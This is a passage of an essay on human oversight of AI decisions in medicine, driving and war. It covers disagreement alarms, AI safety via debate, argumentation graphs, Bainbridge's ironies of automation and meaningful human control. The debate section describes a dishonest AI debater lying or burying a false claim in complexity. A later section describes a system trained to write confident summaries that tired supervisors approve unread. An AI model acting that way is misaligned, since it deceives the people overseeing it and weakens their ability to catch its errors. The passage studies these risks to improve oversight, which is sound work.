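Suppose 30% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 10% of other lesions do (invented figures). The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, the weight, is about 1.1, so bleeding supports a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma. If only 5% of basal cell carcinomas bled, the weight would be about −0.7 and bleeding would count against the diagnosis.

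If the software is usually right and the doctor often isn't, withholding its recommendation deprives her of the most useful thing it could offer. The shortlist is also a partial recommendation, and a doctor may never consider a cancer that the software has left off it. Miller himself isn't sure that people who ignore explanations will pay attention to evidence, and he expects his approach to take more mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

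### A second model that argues back

Dissenting explanations keep the recommendation and add an opponent. If one model labels a hotel review genuine and another labels it fake, the reader sees both labels, each with the words that most influenced it. Formally, for two models *f* and *g* and a case *x*, the explanation of *g*'s prediction is a dissenting explanation whenever

$$f(x) \neq g(x)$$

This is close to Fridman's arguing machines, except that the second system supplies reasons. It also works on a black-box model, because the software that finds the influential words only has to change the text slightly many times, record how the prediction changes, and fit a simple model to the results. In a trial by Reingold and colleagues, readers who saw both sides followed the first model's wrong predictions less often than those who saw only one.

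Like a disagreement alarm, the method also misses errors on which the models agree. The first model in the trial was 87% accurate, which implies about 42 errors on a test set of roughly 320 reviews. The models disagreed on only 32 reviews, and the first model was right on at least 12 of those, so they could have disagreed on at most 20 of its errors, fewer than half.

Reingold and colleagues' remedy is to build a model that disagrees on any chosen case, so that the supervisor can always see an opposing argument. But a dissent that is available for every decision no longer indicates which decisions are doubtful, and the supervisor has to tell good objections from bad ones unaided. In the formula for error after supervision, *r* rises to one, but so does *q*, the share of correct decisions that the supervisor reviews. Manufactured objections may also raise *w*, the chance that the supervisor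 overturns a correct decision after reviewing it.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

All of this assumes that the supervisor can weigh the evidence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses questions too hard for a human to answer or even judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one system wins only if the other loses, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

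Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides the outcome, not every consideration about both places. The scheme depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter.

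An example from mathematics shows how a judge can catch a more capable debater in a lie. Suppose a debater claims there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them. The opponent asks the debater for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 80,000, so at least one is false, and the opponent points to it. The debater must then split that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

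Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let *H* be the judge's verdict on question *q*, equal to 1 if the judge accepts the first debater's answer. With one statement *x* and one reply *y*, the first debater can win if

$$\exists x\, \forall y : H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that some statement survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another pair of these conditions. If debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. That class includes perfect play in games like Go, if the number of turns is limited. A judge who checks a single proposed answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe to be smaller. Irving and colleagues offer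 this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms.

They also tried a small version in which the judge was a program that was shown only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the program identified 59.4% of digits. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

Debate largely doesn't assume that the supervisor knows something extra, so it depends more on the assumption that checking takes little effort. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano found in 2020: a dishonest debater can make a wrong argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short rebuttal. Judges may also favour what they already believe, which is why *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*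 (2026) records their opinions before the debate starts.

Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training. People judge debates while the system learns, and afterwards the system can answer questions without a debate. A hospital that used debate to help decide a patient's care would be using it after training, and would need debaters that had already learned that honesty is the winning strategy.

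### Arguments as a graph

The methods so far leave the person to weigh the arguments in their head, whereas formal argumentation uses an explicit rule. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. He formalised the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best by defining an argument as acceptable relative to a set of arguments if the set attacks each of the argument's attackers.

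His most cautious rule accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and continues until nothing changes. The result is called the grounded extension. Here is an invented and much simplified case, in which a stroke team must decide whether to give a drug that dissolves blood clots:

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| A. Give the drug, because the scan and symptoms fit a clot and began two hours ago. | Nothing |
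| B. Withhold it, because the patient takes a blood thinner and could bleed to death. | A |
| C. The patient stopped the blood thinner a week ago, according to the clinic's record. | B |
| D. That record is out of date, because a pharmacy dispensed more tablets three days ago. | C |

Nothing attacks D, so the rule accepts it. D defeats C, which was the only attack on B, so the rule accepts B as well. B then defeats A. If *F* gives the arguments that a set can defend, the steps are

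$$F(\varnothing) = \{D\}, \quad F(\{D\}) = \{B, D\}, \quad F(\{B, D\}) = \{B, D\}$$

and the verdict is to withhold the drug.

The patient's daughter has brought the new box of tablets, and it is unopened. The clinician therefore rejects D. Now nothing attacks C, which defeats B and so rescues A:

$$F(\varnothing) = \{C\}, \quad F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}, \quad F(\{A, C\}) = \{A, C\}$$

The verdict reverses because of one fact the machine did not have. The clinician could also add the unopened box as a fifth argument that attacks D. This would give the same verdict and let a later reader see why she gave the drug.

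If the two records contradicted each other, C and D would attack each other and the rule would accept nothing. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) explains that the rule leaves such pairs undecided until someone supplies further grounds. The clinician can then see which fact to look for, but the patient still needs a decision.

Dung's rule also ignores how strong an argument is. A doubtful pharmacy record defeats the clinic's record as completely as a blood test would. Newer systems give each argument a starting score between 0 and 1 and let arguments support as well as attack one another. In one common method, an argument with a single attacker and no supporters ends up with

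$$\text{strength} = \text{starting score} \times (1 - \text{strength of the attacker})$$

If A and B start with scores of 0.9, C with 0.7 and D with only 0.3, then C falls to 0.49, B to 0.46 and A to 0.49, just below the midpoint. Without D, A would be 0.66, so the weak record now casts doubt on the treatment without ruling it out. But lowering D's starting score to 0.2 would raise A to 0.54. For anyone who treated 0.5 as the dividing line, that small change in an invented number would change the decision.

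*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using weighted graphs for evaluative AI. Its sketch links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. With neutral weights, it ranks antivirals and antibiotics equally, above a drug that opens the airways. The paper lists properties such a ranking should have, for instance that new evidence for a treatment never lowers its rank. Several existing methods have that property. It is unclear whether any of them keeps the ranking stable when the weights change slightly, and this stability may matter more in medicine.

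### Correcting the machine as well as the case

A language model can write and score these arguments, as in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), where a fixed rule then computes the result. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) divide the work in a similar way for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. Their system, ArgEval, reads four clinical guidelines and builds one general graph of arguments for each of nine treatments. For a new patient, it removes the arguments that don't apply and calculates a score for each treatment.

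ArgEval uses the same graphs for every patient, so a correction carries over to later patients. In one case it ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable chemotherapy. Dejl and colleagues adjusted a few scores for the radiotherapy. They also clarified two definitions, because the software had not recognised that the tumour's position deep in the brain ruled out surgery. Agreement with the reference answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8% across 360 invented patients. The underlying language model also reached 87.8% by answering directly, so the gain is in being able to find and fix a mistake. The reference answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed, and the people making the corrections already knew them. A busy clinician's mistaken correction would also carry over to later patients.

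Researchers call a system contestable if people can challenge it and it can change in response. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes challenges to a single output, to the reasoning behind that output, and to the model as a whole. A loan applicant can object to a refusal without knowing the reason for it. But to object that the bank's software unfairly penalises parental leave, the applicant must see the rule that does so, and a list of the facts that influenced the decision may not reveal it.

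The law mostly gives the right to contest a decision to the person it affects, not to the supervisor. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) discusses Article 22(3) of the EU's data protection regulation, which provides this right for certain solely automated decisions. The paper describes a split between researchers who picture an appeal after the decision and others who want systems that people can challenge from the design stage onwards. An appeal against a life-critical decision may come too late for the patient.

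### Whether the reasons are the machine's own

These designs differ in how much access they need to the system that makes the decision:

| Design | Access needed | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting explanations | Inputs and outputs only | A second model, plus software that estimates which inputs mattered to each model |
| Evaluative AI | None, if a separate model scores the evidence | The model that scores the evidence |
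| Debate, as Irving and colleagues propose it | Control over training | The debating systems themselves |
| ArgEval | Full access, because the graph makes the decision | Arguments that a language model drew from guidelines |

A supervisor who buys a product whose workings are hidden can therefore still get reasons, but a second system will have invented them. Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) accept this in *Reasonable Machines*, suggesting that one network could drive a car while an independent one produces reasons for the car's actions. They argue that people often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards, and that society holds them to account by asking whether those reasons meet moral and legal standards. A machine's reasons could be judged in the same way while its actual workings stay hidden.

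This may be enough to establish that an action was permissible, but it is a weaker way to find errors. A system designed to justify whatever the car does will tend to find a justification, and "the lane markings are clear" would have been a good reason for the San Antonio car to continue straight. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's proposal would be more useful to a supervisor if the second system sometimes failed to find an acceptable reason and treated the failure as a warning.

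ArgEval calculates its decision from the reasons it shows, so anyone can recalculate the result from the graph. But a language model chose the arguments' scores, and nobody can inspect why it gave one argument 0.7 and another 0.4.

Some recent driving models produce reasons along with their plans. Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA researchers described in October 2025, takes in camera video and generates a planned path and a short written explanation of what in the scene calls for it. NVIDIA announced a family of open models under the Alpamayo name in January 2026. AutoVLA, which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented in 2025, can either write out its reasoning or go straight to a path, and its training discourages long reasoning in simple scenes.

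Dejl and colleagues warn against treating such text as a reliable account of how the system reached its decision, citing research in which language models' written reasoning left out factors that had affected their answers. NVIDIA's researchers trained Alpamayo-R1 to keep its text consistent with its path, which makes contradictions between them rarer. But a car could still slow down because of a shadow while its text gave a pedestrian as the reason, and a supervisor could catch that mistake only by looking at the road.

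### How long the person has

A driver with two seconds to react cannot read an argument. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, they would read eight words while the car travelled 63 metres at 70 mph, and they would be looking at the text instead of the road. In San Antonio, the Honda was visible for about 12 seconds, in theory long enough to read a short paragraph, but the driver was already looking at a screen. A spoken alarm that included the reason, such as "stopped car ahead", would have served him better.

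A tumour board, the group of specialists who meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment, can read several pages and send for another test. Most other life-critical decisions fall somewhere between these two, and the times below are only rough:

| Decision | Time to decide | When reasons can help |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a stopped car | Seconds | Before the drive and after a crash |
| Firing at an incoming missile | Seconds to a few minutes | Mainly beforehand, when officers set the rules, and afterwards |
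| Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke | Minutes | During the decision, if the arguments are few and short |
| Reading a flagged head scan | Minutes, many times a day | During the decision, for the doubtful scans |
| Approving a planned air strike | Hours or days | During the decision |
| Choosing treatment for a brain tumour | Days | During the decision |

The number of cases is also a limit. A radiologist could study the arguments about one scan but not about every scan on a long list. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer a plain recommendation because it is easier. An alarm that selects the doubtful cases could make the workload manageable, and to that extent arguing machines and argument-based interfaces complement each other.

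Reasons can also help people after the event, both to assign responsibility and to protect others from the same harm. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) draws a graph of a road accident in which the pedestrian blames the driver and the driver blames the pedestrian. The two claims attack each other, so a court can see that it needs further evidence to decide. Engineers can similarly check a driving model's written reasons for a faulty assumption that might recur in other cars.

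In driving, arguments for and against a decision are probably most useful before anyone sets out. To avoid false alarms, Ford's engineers stopped the cruise control from slowing for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling at high speed. One of the serious reasons against this choice was that a driver who didn't know about it would expect the car to brake. Engineers and regulators could have spent weeks examining both sides, but the driver on Interstate 10 had no chance to.

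## The case that human supervision gives false assurance

Disagreement alarms and argument-based interfaces are meant to help people supervise AI decisions, but sceptics doubt that anyone can do this reliably. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge made the same argument about industrial plants, where operators in control rooms watched equipment that mostly ran itself.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described an irony of automation. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operators keep an arbitrary collection of the rest, and the most important of these is taking over when something goes wrong.

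Automation takes away the practice that operators need to take over from it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice keeps overshooting. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice. If the readings then swing back and forth, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is failing or their own corrections are clumsy. A plant that needs a takeover is also probably behaving abnormally, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

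Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such preparation time.

Bainbridge estimates that even a motivated operator can't stay vigilant for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

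The most serious irony Bainbridge identifies is that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. She writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the machine weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

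Bainbridge's conclusion goes too far for some machines, because a person who is worse than the machine on average can still be better on particular cases. The driver of the Ford in San Antonio only had to look up to see the stopped Honda. The conclusion is strongest where people would struggle to recognise the machine's errors even with full attention.

### The control problem

Philosophers have since applied Bainbridge's argument to machine learning, calling it the control problem. The more reliable a machine becomes, the harder it is for its supervisor to stay engaged enough to step in. The machine may do more than the person can follow, while the person's attention fades, trust grows and skills decline. These philosophers emphasize trust most, because people are better at detecting failures in machines that fail often, and they consider a machine that is almost always right the most dangerous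 to supervise.

Defenders of this account think training cannot remove the tendency, so they look for ways around it. One is to use a machine so plainly fallible that nobody relies on it blindly. Another is to divide the decision and automate only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly. New Zealand's accident insurer planned a system like this in 2018. Its software could approve a simple injury claim without needing anyone to monitor it, but it could not refuse one. Staff decided every claim that the software did not approve.

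The last way around the problem is to wait for a machine that is far better than people. The argument is that a supervisor's complacency hardly matters once the machine passes some very high level of reliability, as with an automatic gearbox, which nobody monitors.

This exception fails to distinguish being better than people from being nearly perfect. One supporting example is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of legal experts. The software easily beat the experts, but it was wrong in one case in four, and a supervisor who always followed it would pass on all of those errors.

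For a nearly perfect machine, the formula for error after supervision gives a clearer test. An attentive supervisor is worth having only if

$$e\,r\,d\,c > (1 - e)\,q\,w$$

where the left side is the rate of errors they remove and the right side the rate of errors they add. Suppose the machine errs once in 100,000 decisions, and an attentive supervisor who reviewed every decision would correct half of the errors (invented figures). That supervisor would do more good than harm only by spoiling fewer than one correct decision in 200,000. Hardly anyone who reads ambiguous scans could manage that, so there the exception holds, and a complacent supervisor does less damage than a vigilant one.

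Other errors are obvious to anyone who looks. On a clear, lit road, an attentive driver will very rarely brake for a car that isn't there, so *w* is close to zero and attention stays valuable however rare the machine's errors become. Ten million decisions at the invented rate would include 100 errors, and an inattentive supervisor would miss about 50 that an attentive one could have corrected. So whether complacency is harmless depends on which errors remain, which can't be inferred from an average error rate.

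Even where the exception holds, it does not justify supervision, because it applies to machines that are safe enough without a supervisor. A company that still advertised the supervisor as a safeguard would be giving false assurance, even if its product was good.

### How oversight can let a flawed system in

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, moves the argument from individuals to institutions. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on how officials should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

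1. The policies let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions provided that a person oversees it.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies expect.
3. The algorithm's faults therefore remain.
4. Officials and the public nevertheless believe that oversight has dealt with the faults, so they scrutinise the algorithm less.
5. The policies therefore help flawed algorithms into use.

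Green cites a good deal of evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk assessments, but typically to detain people the software had recommended releasing. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also reports a counterexample, a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

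Green uses a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling to show how oversight reassures people. The ruling allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a score that cannot change a sentence is useless, and if it can change one, the court should have asked whether the program was good enough.

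A hospital could be misled in the same way even if its supervisors did some good. Suppose it will accept errors in 1% of cases, and a program errs in 5%. The hospital expects its clinicians to correct 90% of those errors, which would leave 0.5%, so it buys the program. The clinicians correct only 30%, which leaves 3.5%. These figures are invented and ignore any errors the clinicians add. Each correction helps a patient, but the hospital would have rejected the program if it had known how few errors its clinicians would correct.

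The claim that oversight lowers scrutiny has less evidence than the claim that people oversee badly. Green supports the first claim with court rulings and agencies' public statements, but he does not compare governments with and without oversight policies. Some agencies might have bought the same software without such a policy. His cases also come mostly from courts, policing and welfare, so his error rates may not apply to medicine or driving, though his reasoning could.

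Another of Green's objections is that if a use of facial recognition is unjust no matter how accurate it is, even excellent supervision only makes that use easier to defend. He also argues that oversight policies let managers and vendors shift blame onto the operator, which is one reason some people care who decides as well as how often the decision is right.

His alternative shifts the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test laypeople in a laboratory first, then practitioners, and keep monitoring after deployment. Without such evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight does not work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge,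 Massachusetts, must approve city departments' surveillance technology.

When a decision needs a lot of individual judgement, Green's default is for a person to make it without an algorithm. When a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would let the algorithm do most or all of the work, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

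Green's test is hard to run for life-critical decisions because errors are rare. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, a trial needs about 100,000 cases to observe 100 errors. Researchers could shorten the trial by making errors more common, but Song and Wolfe found that people miss common hazards much less often than rare ones, so supervisors would catch a larger share of errors in the trial than at work. Under Green's rule, an agency that can't produce the evidence can't deploy the system, which could block one that would have saved lives.

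### Humanwashing and the loss of skill

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. Humanwashing means presenting a system as safe because a person is involved, without disclosing what the person does or whether their involvement helps.

The phrase "human in the loop" has been traced to remotely controlled robots, which sent sensor readings to an operator and received commands back. Software that recommends a treatment or a prison sentence usually has no such return path, so the phrase implies a kind of control that may not exist. Companies also have a legal reason to use the phrase, because adding a person can take a decision outside the EU's protections against solely automated decisions.

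Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence for it. If there is no evident effect, they say, the claim of human supervision is probably humanwashing. This test is fair for advertising but too harsh for judging the supervisor, who may be effective even though nobody has measured it. Wilson and colleagues accept that people and machines can work well together if designers pay attention to how the two combine.

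*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight by reviewers who cannot exercise independent judgement in practice. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to do so. A UK parliamentary committee also found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make their involvement meaningful (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026).

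Proper review also costs money. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that an organisation cannot get the full time savings of general-purpose AI if people also review the work properly. If software writes an analysis that an officer used to write, checking it takes the time and expertise that the force hoped to save.

Mitchell and colleagues add that supervisors' skills decline. People who hand work to an AI agent get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions, the skills they need to check the agent. Beginners may never acquire them. Bainbridge had a similar worry in 1983. Former manual operators were then monitoring the new automated plants, but their successors would not have that experience.

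They also describe how training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval to improve their systems. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because its summary is fluent and confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, the system learns to write more summaries like it, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop only as a possibility. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from programmers, essay writers and users' own accounts, and they call some of it initial. This evidence makes the concern plausible for a radiologist or an officer, but tests of clinicians' own skills after they have worked with AI are more direct.

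### Move the effort, or remove the person

Sceptics disagree about what to do. Green and others would move human effort from individual decisions to design, testing and audit. Bainbridge's view that people could be "impressive problem solvers" without time pressure suggests they are better suited to that work.

She also wrote that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Applied to cars, her rule would forbid a company to rely on the driver for any danger that develops faster than a distracted person can respond.

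Testing and audit can find patterns of error, but they cannot catch each error as it happens. An audit may show that a program misses a certain kind of bleed, but only after some patients have had one. Unless the program can detect cases it cannot handle and stop safely, a person still has to catch the errors that testing missed.

The other conclusion is that the human supervisor should be removed. Google reached it after letting employees try a driver-assistance system called AutoPilot in 2013. According to Business Insider, Google required the employees to watch the road and warned that it would take the system away if cameras in the cars showed that they weren't doing so. One employee fell asleep while the car was travelling at around 55 mph, and Google ended the project.

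John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, said that the better driver assistance gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much. The company therefore decided "to take the human completely out of the loop", according to his remarks in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. This decision went against Fridman's view that managing a driver's attention is the easier problem, and Waymo stood to profit if Krafcik was right.

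The episode shows that instructions and the threat of a penalty did not keep every driver awake. A monitor that responds immediately when the driver looks away might still work, although the one in the San Antonio car had too lenient a test for attention. Removing the driver also does not remove the machine's own errors. Full autonomy is safer only if the machine alone causes less harm than the machine with an imperfect supervisor, and judging that requires the safety records of driverless cars.

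Removing the person also makes testing more important, since nobody is left to correct the errors that testing misses. Full automation is better suited to tasks with a safe fallback. A driverless car can often pull over when it meets a scene it cannot handle, but a program that cannot decide whether to treat a stroke has no similarly safe option.

### What the defenders would need to show

Defenders of supervision reply that many of the discouraging studies put people in artificial or badly designed jobs. The dispute centres on the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. A combined analysis of 18 studies supported this, but few of the studies involved professional operators doing realistic work.

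Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment could not settle the matter. For defenders of human supervision to be right, experts would have to handle failures about as well under heavy automation as under light automation. A convincing test would use realistic work and failures the experts did not expect.

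Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also question whether the existing data on human performance are suitable for designing complex workplaces. Their doubt applies to laboratory successes with a new alarm or interface as well as to laboratory failures, since neither may predict what happens in a control room.

Aviation is the defenders' favourite example, and some of the evidence for it is in Bainbridge's own paper. She cites experiments in which people did better with manual control on a simple task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots reported that an autopilot let them plan more deeply during an aircraft emergency, since they no longer had to fly by hand, but that they planned less deeply with it in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft. This evidence is limited and dates from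 around 1980, but it suggests that automation can help in a crisis if it takes over the routine work and leaves the decisions to the person.

Bainbridge also proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies. These remedies can make supervision effective only if the supervisor practises regularly, the practice carries over to new failures, and the failure leaves enough time to use it. Airlines and hospitals can schedule training, but people who buy cars may not even read the manual. The expense of training is also hardest to justify when the machine seldom fails, which is when Bainbridge thought operators might need the most training.

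*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and better design, arguing that these remedies can increase the problem they are supposed to reduce. Bainbridge had noticed one instance of this, in which companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

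Mitchell and colleagues do not want to abandon supervision either. They suggest rotating people between tasks, having them sometimes work without AI, and planting known errors to test whether people catch them. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. A hospital could plant an error in a queue of scans and correct it before it reached a patient, but planting one in a car travelling at 70 mph would be unsafe.

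Another recommendation is that supervisors record their own view before they see the machine's. This can work only if their unaided judgement is good enough to reveal the machine's mistakes. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) describes a randomised study of 48 physicians in which judging first did not improve performance.

Good oversight may depend as much on a supervisor's colleagues as on the interface. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that its quality depends on relationships among the people around the system. If so, experiments with one person and one machine leave out much of what makes supervision succeed or fail. But employers would have to make sure those relationships support the supervisor, for instance by backing a nurse who stops an infusion on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

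## The case that a person must decide whatever the error rate

The arguments for and against supervision so far depend mostly on how many errors it prevents. But some philosophers and lawyers hold that a person must make the decision to kill someone or to refuse them treatment, even if a machine would decide more accurately.

Suppose a hospital's software would wrongly refuse intensive care to 10 patients in 10,000, and its doctors would wrongly refuse it to 12 (invented figures). Under a moderate version of the position, having a person decide has some value, which may or may not outweigh two more wrongful refusals. Under a strict version, the doctors must decide however many more patients they would wrongly refuse than the software.

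### Someone must answer for a death

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so neither can fairly be blamed, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that the usual ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

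Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, if they disclosed the weapon's limits and could not predict its choices.
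3. The commander cannot, if the weapon chose the target and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. The weapon cannot, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Armies therefore should not use such weapons.

The third premise looks weakest. A commander who cannot predict which targets a weapon will get wrong may still know that it gets one in 50 wrong, and can be held responsible for launching it. Sparrow accepts that commanders already take such risks with ordinary weapons that go astray, but he thinks blaming them becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choices itself.

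Even if Sparrow is right, his argument may not require a person to make each decision. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a weapon's actions in advance. Someone would then be answerable for each death, although nobody had approved the individual attacks. That may not be enough if answerability matters because victims' families deserve an explanation, since the volunteer may have little to tell them beyond the weapon's general error rate.

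### The wrong done to the victim

The other main argument concerns the victim. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, partly because they have neither morality nor a life to lose. Applied to medicine as well as war, the argument has three steps:

1. Respect for a person requires that whoever decides to kill them or refuse them care understands what they stand to lose.
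2. A machine cannot understand this.
3. A machine that makes such a decision therefore wrongs the person, even if a careful human would have decided the same.

People often fall short of the first premise too. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and an exhausted doctor may give a patient's case 30 seconds. Defenders can reply that the crew and the doctor were capable of understanding, so others can criticise them for not trying. This explains why their failure is a different kind of wrong from a machine's, but it is less clear why the victim would be wronged less.

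Another objection to the argument is that patients may want the more accurate decision. In the hospital example, someone who did not know whether they would fall ill would have good reason to choose the software, because it makes two fewer wrongful refusals. A doctor who insisted on deciding out of respect for that person would be overriding the person's preference. The objection is weaker in war, because the people an army attacks have not agreed to either way of deciding.

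The argument doesn't cover every life-critical decision. Software that refuses a patient a ventilator makes a judgement about that patient, but a car that fails to brake for a stopped vehicle makes no judgement about the person inside it. The case for a human decision is therefore stronger for targeting and rationing than for driving. It is also stronger for refusing care than for granting it, which fits the New Zealand insurer's rule that software could approve a claim but not reject one.

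### What counts as control

If a person must decide, someone has to specify what deciding involves, since a person can press a button without controlling much. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a philosophical theory of free will, on which people control their actions if they act from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Meaningful human control has two conditions:

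- **Tracking.** The whole system, including its human members, responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

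Tracking would fail if a weapon kept firing after its targets surrendered, because surrender is a reason to stop. Tracing would fail if nobody who built or used the weapon could have understood that it might do this.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Engineers could in principle meet both through good design, while an officer who approved every strike without understanding the weapon might not meet either. The definition is therefore closer to Sparrow's demand that someone be answerable than to the demand that a person make every choice.

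A driver using Fridman's disagreement alarm might approach a construction site where worn lane markings lead the car's software and the second network to steer differently. The alarm sounds, and the driver looks up, sees workers behind a barrier and steers away from them. The system has tracked a relevant reason, the workers' safety, even though neither network may have detected the workers. In a case like the San Antonio crash, the alarm would probably stay silent, so the system would track the reason to brake only if the driver happened to be looking. Tracking under this alarm therefore depends on how reliably the alarm finds errors and how well the driver responds to it.

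Tracing requires the driver to know, for instance, that the alarm will not warn of a stopped car, but not to understand neural networks. A driver who reads the manual or attends a short lesson could learn this. The after-market version that Fridman's group imagined is harder to trace. Its maker would understand the second network but not the carmaker's software, while the carmaker might know nothing about the alarm. The driver would be the only person connected to both, and probably the one who understood them least. The engineer who set the disagreement threshold would also have to answer for any error that produced too little disagreement to trigger the alarm.

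### The moral crumple zone

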